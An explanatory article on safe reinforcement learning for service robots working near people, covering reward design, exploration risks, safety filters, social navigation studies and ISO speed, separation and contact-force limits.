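# Safe reinforcement learning for service robots near people

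## What is a learning service robot, and how can it hurt someone?

Service robots do useful tasks for people outside industrial production, for example in homes, hospitals, shops or offices. They clean floors, carry meals, guide visitors and help disabled people eat. Engineers used to program nearly all of this behaviour by hand, and they still program much of it. A learning service robot gets some of its behaviour from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe RL covers methods for preventing the robot from hurting people, both while it learns and afterwards, when it works among them.

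*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the glossary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed, motor-driven mechanism with a degree of autonomy, meaning it can do its tasks from its current state and sensing without human intervention. A service robot performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, in personal or professional use, while an industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes, used for automation in an industrial environment. Some machines combine the two. *World Robotics*, the market survey of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counts a wheeled base with an arm on top as two robots, the base as a service robot and the arm as an industrial one. A more useful distinction for safety is IFR's between professional service robots, which need a trained operator, and consumer robots, which anyone should be able to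 set up and run safely.

The classic industrial arm works inside a cage, so it can swing a car door at full speed with nobody within reach, and opening the gate stops it. A service robot has no cage. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the safety standard for these machines, is based on the premise that they need to interact closely with people, including through physical contact. In guidance on the previous edition, ISO (2019) lists "interaction without guards" among the standard's basic concepts, and the first worked example is a mobile servant robot marked "high risk". As of June 2026, the final draft of the new edition, which is meant to replace the 2014 edition, was in ISO's approval phase.

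One such robot might have a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and one arm with a gripper. Its job is to bring a cup of tea from the kitchen counter to someone at the table. A second person is unloading the dishwasher, a child may run in, and the chair has moved since yesterday.

### How the robot learns

*MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026), a set of simulated kitchen tasks for testing robots' memory, uses a robot almost identical to this one. At each step the learned program receives three colour images from the robot's cameras, a plain-language instruction, and twelve numbers giving the positions of seven arm joints, two gripper fingers, two head joints and the torso. It returns thirteen numbers. Seven are targets for the arm joints, one opens or closes the gripper, two aim the head, one sets the torso height, and two set the forward and turning speeds of the base.

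Those thirteen numbers make up one **action**. The **policy**, usually a neural network, is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The **state** is the whole situation, including where everyone stands and how fast they are moving. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) distinguishes the state from the observation, which is the part of the state that reaches the robot, and notes that researchers often treat the two as the same for simplicity. In a kitchen they differ, because a child behind the open refrigerator door is part of the state but appears in none of the three images.

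After each action comes a **reward**, a number that follows from a formula the designers wrote beforehand. They might give 10 points when the cup stands on the table, deduct 0.01 for every step so that the robot does not dawdle, and deduct 5 for a spill. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out in the standard form:

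$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

When the policy π controls the robot for one run, τ, the robot receives a reward r_t at each step t. The formula multiplies each reward by γ^t, adds up the results, and averages that total over all the ways a run could go. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

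The discount in this formula shrinks the penalty for harm that happens later. Suppose the robot takes ten steps a second and spills tea, and someone slips on it a minute later. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for the fall is discounted to about a quarter of one percent of its full size at the moment of the spill. The formula also averages over outcomes, so it can favor a small risk of serious harm. Suppose a shortcut past the dishwasher saves 20 steps, worth 0.2 points, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the person there, for which the penalty is 100 points. The expected loss is 0.1 points, so the policy with the best score takes the shortcut. The formula contains no **safety constraint**, which is a condition that must hold whatever the task, such as a minimum distance or a maximum contact energy.

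At the start of training, the agent, meaning the program that learns, does not know which actions earn reward, soon or in the long run (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). It has to find out by trying them, which is called **exploration**. For the kitchen robot, early exploration means an arm that flails. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn that such actions can damage the robot or its surroundings, or hurt people nearby. They therefore treat safety during exploration and safety during execution, when the robot runs the finished policy, as separate problems.

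Designers usually address the first problem by letting the flailing happen in simulation. A physics engine can run many copies of the kitchen at once, and an arm that sweeps through a simulated person injures nobody. *InCoM* (2026), a study of how a mobile robot coordinates its base and arm, gathered its training data this way, with RL in a simulator. Simulation is less reassuring once engineers transfer the policy to the real machine. The simulator can supply the exact position of the target object and a signal that the grasp has succeeded, which a real robot typically lacks. Zhang and colleagues find that simulation differs from reality especially in contact, where friction, soft materials and tight clearances matter. Designers respond by randomly varying masses, friction and sensor noise during training, so that the policy does not depend on one virtual kitchen. This exposes the policy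 to more conditions but does not establish that the real kitchen falls within their range.

### From the camera to the motors, and where a rule can act

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which perception interprets the sensor data, a planner or policy proposes what to do, and a controller turns the proposal into motor commands. The robot's motion changes the room, and the sensors detect the change. Some newer systems merge several of these stages into one network that maps images and instructions directly to actions. A separate safety function can run alongside the chain, with its own sensors and the ability to stop the robot independently.

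| Layer | Its job while the robot fetches the cup | Where a rule can act |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates where the cup, chair and people are | No rule of its own, but rules further down depend on these estimates |
| Learned policy | Proposes the next joint targets and base speed | In the reward, or in the training problem |
| Motion controller | Turns the proposal into motor commands | On the action, just before it reaches the controller |
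| Motors and brakes | Move, hold or stop the robot | They carry out whatever rule the other layers impose |
| Separate safety function | Monitors quantities such as speed or distance and stops the robot | In independent safety hardware |

Designers can put a safety rule in the reward by attaching points to safe behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this with a real robot arm that carries a knife through a kitchen. The intended reward favours keeping the knife away from the stove and a cat, and not pointing the blade at the cat. The learning method has to work out that these things matter and that the distances to a mug, a Lego piece and a Rubik's cube do not. The rule is only as good as the reward, and the trade-off in the dishwasher example remains.

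In constrained RL, the safety rule is part of the training problem. Designers define a safety cost, such as the time spent too close to a person, separately from the reward. They then seek the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the measured cost below a set limit. Once training ends, nothing checks the policy's individual actions.

A safety filter checks each action while the robot is operating and changes it if it would break a constraint. If the policy outputs full speed towards the table and the child has just run in, the filter lowers the speed. Some filters allow an action only if a checked backup motion, usually braking, will still be available afterwards.

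*A rule in independent safety hardware* uses a circuit or a separate computer to limit the robot, whatever the policy does. The contents of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* list stopping, speed control, sensing of the surroundings, stability control and force control as separate requirements for the safety-related control system. Tsai and colleagues' whole argument depends on this independence. The parts that do the task may fail, but they must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism.

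The lower layers matter most for force, and the reason lies in how the controller works. In *InCoM*, eleven of the policy's thirteen outputs are small changes in joint position, which go to PD (proportional-derivative) controllers. A controller of this kind typically sets the motor torque at each joint to

$$\text{torque} = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where q is the joint's position, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes. Now put a forearm in the way. The joint stops short and the error stays, so the motor goes on pushing. If the policy moves the target further behind the forearm, the push grows. The policy only ever asked for a position, and the person receives a force.

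A policy with the inputs of *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* could not measure that force, because its twelve body readings are all positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision helps a robot to anticipate contact but cannot by itself limit contact force. In their example, a robot is told to wipe a table without pressing on a cup, but its vision system mistakes the cup for part of the table. The plan would therefore pass any check that works on language. The error becomes apparent only when the hand pushes into the cup and the force rises, and a force limit in the lowest layer can still catch it then.

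### How it can hurt someone

ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The draft standard covers many hazards that have little to do with learning, such as batteries, noise, hot surfaces and static electricity. A policy changes how the robot moves, so the hazards of motion are the ones safe RL has to deal with.

**Impact.** The base can roll into a shin, or the arm can swing into a face. The energy of motion is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 100 kg robot carries 50 joules at one metre per second and 12.5 at half that speed. ISO defines hazardous speed for a point on the robot and allows it to be relative. This matters in the kitchen, where a wrist can move fast while the base stands still, and a child running towards the robot adds their own speed to the collision. Some parts of the body are more easily injured than others, so contact limits vary by body part.

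**Clamping** happens when the gripper closes on a finger or the base pins a leg against the dishwasher. This is constrained contact, where the body part can't move away as it could in an ordinary bump because something is behind it. Low speed offers less protection here because a slow motor can keep squeezing. If the robot stops and its joints hold their position, the leg stays pinned.

**The robot can fall over.** When the torso is raised and the arm is stretched out over the table, the centre of mass shifts towards the edge of the base. A rug, a sharp turn or a shove can then tip the robot over. ISO has separate headings for instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision. The policy can affect all three because it sets the height of the torso, the reach of the arm and the speed of the base.

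**A dropped or spilled load** of hot tea can scald someone the robot never touches. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed arm carried water. When the stopping method did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. Accounting for the liquid reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees but lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds. At one metre per second, the extra 0.14 seconds could carry a robot up to 14 cm further towards whoever is in the way.

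**Harm through an object that the robot moves.** The knife near the cat is the simple case, since the blade makes the arm longer and sharper than it is in a model of the bare robot. Tsai and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still pull the pitcher to the floor. Every step of that motion would pass a check on the distance between the arm and the pitcher.

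### Three claims that sound alike

A manufacturer who calls the kitchen robot safe could mean any of three things.

In 300 deliveries in a test kitchen, the robot hurt nobody. This result is evidence about the whole machine, with its real brakes and real tea, and no other kind of evidence can replace it. But even if each delivery carried an independent one-percent chance of an injury, a run of 300 would still be injury-free about one time in twenty. The result also applies only to kitchens and people like those in the test.

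The policy was trained to avoid harm. During training, the robot lost points whenever its arm came within 30 cm of a person, and it learned to keep further away. This is a reason to expect fewer close passes, but it doesn't limit what the robot will do when the lighting is unusual or someone kneels to pick up a spoon.

Harm can be ruled out under stated assumptions. For example, if people move no faster than two metres per second, the sensors detect them within a tenth of a second and the brakes work as specified, then the arm stops before it can touch anyone. A mathematical argument covers every case that meets these conditions, including cases nobody tested. Zhang and colleagues grade families of methods by the strength of their guarantees, giving the highest grade only to those backed by this type of argument and the lowest to those backed only by empirical evidence.

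Such a proof holds only under its stated conditions and covers only the harm specified in it. In the example, the arm may have stopped as proved, but the tea may still spill onto someone's lap. The protection can also fail if the robot's inputs are wrong. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of CORE on a four-legged robot. CORE uses camera images to work out where the robot should not go, then keeps it out of those areas. The robot stayed behind the boundary when it was correctly placed, and the remaining failures came from misreading the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place.

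## Why is it hard for a robot to learn among people?

Trial and error is much harder in a real building than in a simulator. In a kitchen or an office corridor, each trial runs in real time, somebody has to tidy up after failures, and the people nearby are exposed to every failure. Those people also react to the robot, so their behaviour changes while the robot is learning about it.

### The number of trials

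Robots can need a great deal of practice to learn a task. In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) taught wheeled robots with one arm to sort rubbish that office workers had thrown into the wrong bin. The training data came to 9,527 robot-hours, more than a year of non-stop work for a single machine, and took 23 robots in three office buildings 24 months to gather. The best version moved about 84% of misplaced objects to the right bin in difficult test scenes. Even a single skill can take a huge number of attempts. In QT-Opt, an older system described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), seven robot arms made more than 580,000 attempts at grasping objects.

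The waste-sorting robots received 1 point for a correct sort and 0 for anything else, so a robot moving at random would almost never get a reward to learn from. Herzog and colleagues first wrote a simple grasping script that worked about 20% of the time. They then added training in simulation and had 20 robots practise at sorting stations in a laboratory, well away from the office workers.

A robot needs far fewer trials if it starts from a competent policy. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a policy already trained on large sets of recorded robot data. They ran it on 16 two-armed robots that brewed tea, mixed cocktails and restocked shelves. Success averaged 95% across eight tasks, typically after only a few hours of real practice, with people stepping in at times to correct the robots. The need for many trials is probably the difficulty that has shrunk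 the most. But a success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a dropped cocktail and a struck bystander would both count as failed attempts.

### Trying things out next to someone

Even a competent policy must explore to improve, and exploring can temporarily make it worse. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, compared several ways of improving a policy that already steered a robot through simulated crowds. One of these, residual RL, keeps the original policy unchanged and learns a correction to add to its actions. During training, the robot reached its goal less often and took longer than it had before training. Residual RL later earned slightly more reward than the group's own method, but in a real corridor, people would first have had to share the space with the robot while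 it performed worse.

The cause is how such methods usually explore. Suppose a robot can pass a person on the left or the right. A standard policy settles on one action, such as passing just to the left, and adds random noise to it. Some of the noisy actions steer the robot into the person. Nagahisa and colleagues instead froze a policy that can produce several distinct motions and let RL choose only among those. The robot then explores mostly by switching between left and right. This maintained performance much better, apart from a slight early drop in the densest crowd. The method narrows what the robot tries, but it doesn't check whether each motion is safe.

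Robots that choose their own practice tasks can go wrong even earlier, by choosing an unsafe task. In AutoRT, another system in the *Physical AI* survey, a language model proposes tasks, and a filter based on a written "robot constitution" is meant to reject the unsafe ones. The filter rejected only 17 of 31 unsafe proposals, so people had to keep watch.

### Nobody resets the kitchen

In a simulator, software resets the scene after each attempt, for example by putting a cup back on the counter. With a real robot, a person usually has to do this. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Find Something You Can't Do* that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is meant to learn. Their system, FIND, avoids the problem by choosing each task to suit how the last one left the scene. If a cube is in a bowl, the robot practises taking it out. A model that interprets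 images judges whether the attempt worked by comparing pictures from before and after.

In one six-hour run, a tabletop arm made 456 attempts and needed a person's help 30 times, mostly because an object had landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Across five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. All eight tasks came in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, but much of a service robot's work can't be reversed. For example, a robot can't undo a tea spill, or repeat an encounter with a person it has startled as if it were the first.

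Using more robots doesn't by itself remove the human work in training. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots improved a shared policy from their own runs, but operators still marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, automated nearly the whole routine. They built eight identical stations, each with two fixed arms, for tasks such as pushing a pin into a 4 mm hole or cutting a zip tie. At each station a coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software, revises the training method between experiments. Before that can start, the agent and its human supervisors set up the practice environment:

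- **Motion limits.** The arms may move only within a set region and in set ways. If an arm breaks a limit, the attempt fails at once and a reset begins.
- **Rewards from sensors.** A program returns 1 or 0 for each attempt. For the pin, it combines the camera's view of the alignment, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force. People supply a few minutes of example successes and failures, and the agent writes the program to match.
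- **Automatic resets.** Another program finds the parts with the cameras, grips them while monitoring motor torque for signs of slipping, and returns them to the start of the hardest step.

Pin insertion took more than an hour and a half to become nearly perfect with one station, and about 40 minutes with eight. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, with the robot allowed up to eight retries before an attempt counts as a failure. Three coding agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real arms.

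The stations ran unattended, so the system did not have to account for bystanders. Xiao and colleagues limit the force of the grippers, mainly to protect the gripper, the parts and the fixtures. The other arm joints use the PD control described earlier, which keeps pushing when something blocks the arm. ENPIRE can also let an arm cross a limit, record a failure and then reset, which would not suit a kitchen. If the limit is there to protect someone's face, crossing it may injure them before the reset begins, and the reset then moves the arm near them again.

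### Simulated people are too polite

Much of the research on robots that move through crowds uses CrowdNav, a simulator whose pedestrians follow a rule called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), under which everyone does a share of the avoiding. According to *DR-MPC* (Han, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), when the simulated people can see the robot, they step aside, so the policy learns to push through them. The usual remedy is to make the robot invisible to them, but then nobody steps aside, and the policy cannot learn how its own movements affect people.

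In a separate experiment, the Kyushu University group behind diffusion steering trained a robot for 100,000 simulated runs with two cooperative pedestrians (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation*). They then put it in a room with two real people who ignored it. The robot collided in 60% of 30 runs, typically because it tried to cut in front of someone who did not give way. After 100 more practice runs on the physical robot, it had learned to wait, and its collision rate with real people fell to 40%.

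The robot had 18 collisions before practice and 12 after, a difference that could be luck. The evidence from virtual pedestrians is firmer, with collisions falling from 44% to 18% over 50 runs. The robot also practiced among virtual pedestrians, because long sessions with real people were impractical. It drove around a real room while software added people to its inputs.

Simulated pedestrians now walk more realistically, but their reactions to a robot lag behind. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) takes its pedestrians from ordinary walking videos, and a policy trained on them succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a physical robot. But those pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. *RANGER* (2026) lists a similar limitation. Its simulated pedestrians do not fully respond to the robot, so the policy gets little practice at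 mutual yielding.

### People the robot detects late or not at all

Han and colleagues had to estimate people's positions with a laser scanner, which missed some people and detected others who were not there. Their software treated each person as a circle, so an outstretched foot could lie outside it. When someone turned on the spot, the estimated centre of their body shifted, so they seemed to have moved.

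The detector in the Kyushu experiment often mistook furniture and other fixed objects for people, so Nagahisa and colleagues added a step that removed static objects from its detections. Depending on how it works, such a step might also remove a person who is standing still. The 2025 survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* links real-world failures to noisy perception, people hidden behind objects and human behaviour that was missing from the simulator.

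Information about people also arrives late. The robot in *DR-MPC* chose a new action every 0.2 seconds. If a robot drives at 1 metre per second towards someone walking towards it at 1.4, the gap shrinks by 48 centimetres in that time, before any processing delay and before the brakes act. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that a robot can still be some distance from an obstacle and already be unable to avoid it. Derajić's learned safety functions account for speed, braking and moving obstacles, and are built never to count the space an obstacle occupies as safe. This guarantee covers only obstacles that the robot has detected and represented.

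### Four hours of practice among real people

In *DR-MPC* (deep residual model predictive control, 2024), Han and colleagues trained a small four-wheeled robot on site among real people, with no simulation beforehand.

Someone first drove the robot once along a route. After that a conventional controller could follow the route by model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first move and then plans again. This controller takes no account of people. A neural network therefore proposes six ways to avoid them, each with a different combination of speed and turning. The program picks one and blends it with the controller's action:

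$$a = \alpha\,a_{\text{avoid}} + (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{MPC}}, \qquad \alpha = \text{clip}(\alpha_{\text{raw}} + \tanh\beta,\; 0,\; 1)$$

The network outputs α_raw, a number between 0 and 1, for each situation. β is a single number that training adjusts. It starts at −0.8, which subtracts about 0.66 from α_raw. At first, then, α is usually at or near zero and the robot mostly follows its route. As β rises towards zero, the learned part gains influence.

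This lets the robot drive sensibly on its first day, but it would still drive into people, so Han and colleagues added a check for unfamiliar situations. If the program has too little stored experience similar to the current situation, it predicts the next two seconds, assuming people keep walking in a straight line at the same speed. If the proposed action would take the robot into a buffer zone around someone, the program looks for alternatives that pass the check and takes the one closest to the route controller's choice.

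There is no such check in familiar situations, where Han and colleagues acknowledge that the robot keeps exploring and may still collide. In their simulation, more than 95% of situations counted as familiar by the end of training, so the check rarely applied by then. As it applied less often, the robot entered people's buffer zones more often for a while before improving again.

Training on the real robot used 3.75 hours of data and took about 15 hours. The robot paused after every 500 steps, or 100 seconds of driving, so that the network could update, and its batteries needed charging. After a failure, it returned to the nearest acceptable position and continued. Up to four people moved around it, all of them already familiar with the robot.

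The team then compared four policies over six test loops each. The adjusted simulation included sensing delays and limits on acceleration and detection range.

| Policy | Steps per loop | Entries into a person's buffer zone, per loop | Entries into the buffer at the corridor's edge, per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 158.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Trained in plain simulation | 175.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
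| Trained in adjusted simulation | 161.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Trained on the real robot | 146.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The robot that had practised among people was the fastest and made the fewest errors. But over six loops, 0.3 and 0.5 entries per loop come to about two and three entries in total, too few to establish that real practice made the robot safer around people than simulation did. The corridor results are clearer, with roughly 19 entries for plain simulation, nine for adjusted simulation and none for real training. The policy from plain simulation oversteered because it had never dealt with delayed information. Progress levelled off after about four hours of data. Han and colleagues note that they did not test people who stop to stare at the robot or deliberately block it.

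The two Kyushu studies of 2026 have since taken learning on physical robots further. In the study on collisions with uncooperative pedestrians, all the learning ran on the robot's own small computer. In the diffusion-steering study, a real robot practised at up to half a metre per second and largely kept its success rate while it learned, whereas a rival method's rate fell sharply in one of two tests. But both robots practised among virtual pedestrians, and Nagahisa and colleagues state that they have not yet validated diffusion steering's learning process among real pedestrians. Exploration has become gentler since 2024, but in this line of work it also no longer takes place around real people.

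### The frozen robot

A robot can also be too cautious to work, for example if it must avoid every place where a person could be. Someone who can walk at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within three metres after two seconds, an area of about 28 square metres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes tests of a robot in a 20-square-metre space in a university cafeteria, which held up to thirty diners at lunchtime. Under that rule, a single diner near the middle could block the whole space.

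The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, the journal version of the cafeteria work, calls this the "freezing robot problem". *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains why better prediction does not solve it. Even a robot that knew everyone's exact path would swerve or freeze if it treated those paths as fixed, because a dense crowd may have no gap until someone moves to make one.

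People do make room for each other, and Trautman and colleagues built this into their planner. It estimates how likely whole sets of paths are, with the robot's path among them. For every pair of walkers at every moment, it multiplies the likelihood by

$$1 - s\,e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. If the two are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and changes little. If they would collide, it drops to 1 − s, which makes that whole set of paths unlikely. The most likely set is then often one in which everybody bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own part of it.

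Over 488 runs among ordinary diners in a cafeteria, the full version of this planner performed about as well at densities near one person per square metre as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

It works only if people cooperate. Trautman and colleagues assume that their model describes people correctly, but remark that this is presumably untrue. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot to stop it in an emergency, and probably influenced the crowd as well. People also have to notice the robot. Diners hardly saw the first version, a camera at about waist height with a laptop on top, so the team gave it a torso, a head and a sun hat. A running child or someone reading a phone may still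 not notice it, and a person with a walking frame may notice it but be unable to step aside. The Kyushu robot that cut in front of people had learned to rely on this kind of cooperation.

One compromise is to let the robot take more risk only when it would otherwise be stuck. The safety filter in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts with a strict limit on risk. If no action satisfies the limit, the filter relaxes it until one does, up to a fixed ceiling, though sometimes no action is permitted even then. The method also relies on perfect measurements of where people are now, and it tends to accept the most risk where the crowd leaves the least room for error.

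### What more practice can and cannot fix

More data and better simulation help when the robot lacks experience that someone can safely provide. The simulator built from walking videos runs about 1,000 steps a second, so it could run as many steps as *DR-MPC*'s entire training set in just over a minute. Adding realistic delays and limits to a simulator halved the corridor errors. Resets are largely an engineering problem, at least for objects that a robot can put back. Simulated people who react to the robot would also help, but somebody first has to record how real people react, and those reactions may change as people get used to the robot.

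Training cannot enable a robot to see a child hidden behind an open refrigerator door. The robot could learn to slow down near such doors, but only if its training included enough examples of children running out from behind them, and nobody should collect that data in a real kitchen. Han and colleagues call social navigation a long-tail problem, meaning that rare situations matter a great deal. Even with simulated people who followed fixed rules, their robot never completely stopped entering buffer zones. A heavy robot also needs a certain distance to brake, however well it has learned.

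The policy cannot be the only protection during training, because it improves partly by making mistakes. People nearby need a safeguard that works whatever the policy has learned so far, such as a speed limit low enough to allow for someone the sensors have missed, or a force limit that still holds after contact. Someone has to set these limits before training starts.

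## What safety rules apply near people, and where do their limits come from?

Engineers protect people near a moving robot mainly in two ways. Under **speed and separation monitoring**, the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can touch it. Under **power and force limiting**, the robot may still be moving when it touches someone, but the contact must be too weak to injure them. Both rules, and most of their numerical limits, come from factories, where robot arms began to share workbenches with people. Some of those limits are poorly suited to homes.

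### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a minimum gap. While the robot is coming to rest, both it and the person keep moving, so the gap must be at least as long as the distance they cover together. If the brakes slow the robot at a steady rate, that distance is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_b + C$$

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed towards them, t_r is the time the robot needs to detect them and start braking, t_b is the braking time, and C is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 cm in that half second and the arm covers 30, so the gap must be 1.1 metres plus the margin. At half the speed, the same brakes need half the time, and the gap shrinks to about 58 cm.

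The speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the top speed of any part of the body. It may be too low for a home. In a footnote to the draft standard for service robots, ISO (2024) cautions designers to consider whether the data in ISO 13855 suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. If a child runs at 3 metres per second, the gap in the example has to be 1.8 metres. With a gap of 1.1 metres, the child reaches the arm while it is still moving at about half a metre per second.

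The rule can also greatly reduce how much work a robot gets done. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing jobs such as stacking blocks and driving screws at a robot's workbench, then simulated how an arm would have moved among them. When the arm had to stop whenever any part of a person came within 1.17 metres of its base, it completed only 6.8% of the motion that an unrestricted arm would have. A robot that continually measures where people are can do much better, and may keep working with someone about 20 cm away. But a robot that helps a person out of a chair has to move while touching them, which the rule forbids.

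### Bumps and clamping

Power and force limiting allows such contact. The acceptable force depends on whether the contact is constrained, with the body part clamped as described earlier, or **unconstrained**, with the body part free to move away. A body part can also be clamped between two parts of the robot.

The industrial standard also divides each contact into two phases. The first half second is the transient phase, when the force rises to a brief peak. The quasi-static phase follows, when the robot may keep squeezing. Thumm and colleagues treat the second phase as negligible in unconstrained contact, because the body part has already moved away. In constrained contact, both phases matter and need different remedies.

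Many robots detect a collision from a change in motor current and then stop. According to Thumm and colleagues, this reaction comes too late to reduce the first peak in force much, so it mostly helps against the squeeze that follows. The peak depends largely on the robot's speed and mass at impact, and a controller can only limit it beforehand. How hard the robot then squeezes depends on what its motors do after contact. The PD controllers described earlier keep pushing towards their target, so a robot that has clamped someone's hand needs a controller that gives way or backs off.

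### What the pain studies measured

The best-known contact limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for people and industrial robots that share a workspace. Its authors based them on the point at which people begin to feel pain, as Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, explain. For each region of the body, the specification gives a maximum force and a maximum pressure. It then treats the body part as a spring, which turns the force limit into an energy limit:

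$$E_{\max} = \frac{f_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

Here f_max is the greatest permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. With made-up round numbers, a force limit of 100 newtons and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre give an energy limit of half a joule. A stiffer body part reaches the same force with less energy, so its energy limit is lower.

In most of the experiments behind such limits, researchers used a blunt object to press or strike a volunteer's body part while it could not move away, and the volunteer reported when the pain began. Thumm and colleagues find that these studies seem to confirm the standard's limits for blunt constrained contact, though results vary widely between studies.

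Kirschner and colleagues tested skin damage on tissue in the laboratory and found the standard's limits too high to prevent injury from sharp or edged tools in constrained contact. A later study of unconstrained contact found serious skin injuries only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. Thumm and colleagues used both studies to set their limits for sharp tools, assuming that human skin behaves like the skin of dew claws, the small extra digits on some animals' legs.

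The resulting limits are based on two kinds of harm. Thumm and colleagues allow a wedge-shaped tool to strike a free hand with 2 joules, but a blunt one with only 0.49. The wedge limit is higher because it is based on damage to the skin, whereas the blunt limit is based on the onset of pain. A robot could therefore obey the wedge limit and still hurt someone.

### From energy to speed

A controller cannot set an energy directly, so designers convert the limit into a speed by rearranging the formula for the energy of motion:

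$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m v^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max} = \sqrt{2E/m}$$

The right mass to use is the **effective mass**, which is how heavy the robot feels in a collision. An arm that gives way at its joints feels lighter than its full weight. Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.261 kg at the point of contact for the arm in one of their experiments. The table shows their energy limits for three body parts and the resulting speed limits for that mass.

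| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, body part free to move | Edge, body part clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J, 0.48 m/s | 0.375 J, 0.42 m/s | 0.02 J, 0.10 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J, 0.87 m/s | 0.2 J, 0.31 m/s | 0.02 J, 0.10 m/s |
| Face | 0.11 J, 0.23 m/s | 0.11 J, 0.23 m/s | 0.02 J, 0.10 m/s |

The limits for blunt contact are the same whether or not the body part can move, because Thumm and colleagues took them directly from the industrial standard. The arm may touch a hand at almost half a metre per second with a rounded surface, but at only a fifth of that speed if it could trap the hand under an edge.

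These speeds assume that all of the arm's energy goes into the body part, which is reasonable for a clamped hand and cautious for a free one. ISO/TS 15066 is less cautious here because it also counts the mass of the body part, m_h. In place of the robot's mass m_r it uses the smaller quantity

$$\mu = \frac{m_h\,m_r}{m_h + m_r}$$

A hand has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg, which makes μ about 0.53 kg for this arm. The same 0.49 joules then corresponds to almost 1.4 metres per second instead of 0.48. A designer who uses the higher speed has to be sure the hand is free to move.

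The ISO/TS 15066 formula uses the relative speed of the robot and the person. Thumm and colleagues, like most researchers who use power and force limiting, assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact. A toddler who runs into a slow or stationary arm adds energy to the collision that no limit on the arm can remove.

### Is a quarter of a metre per second slow enough?

Some designers skip the calculation and use the industrial standard's reduced-speed mode, in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, the 4.261 kg arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy. This is well within the limits for a blunt contact with the hand or chest, slightly above the limit for the face, and more than six times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge.

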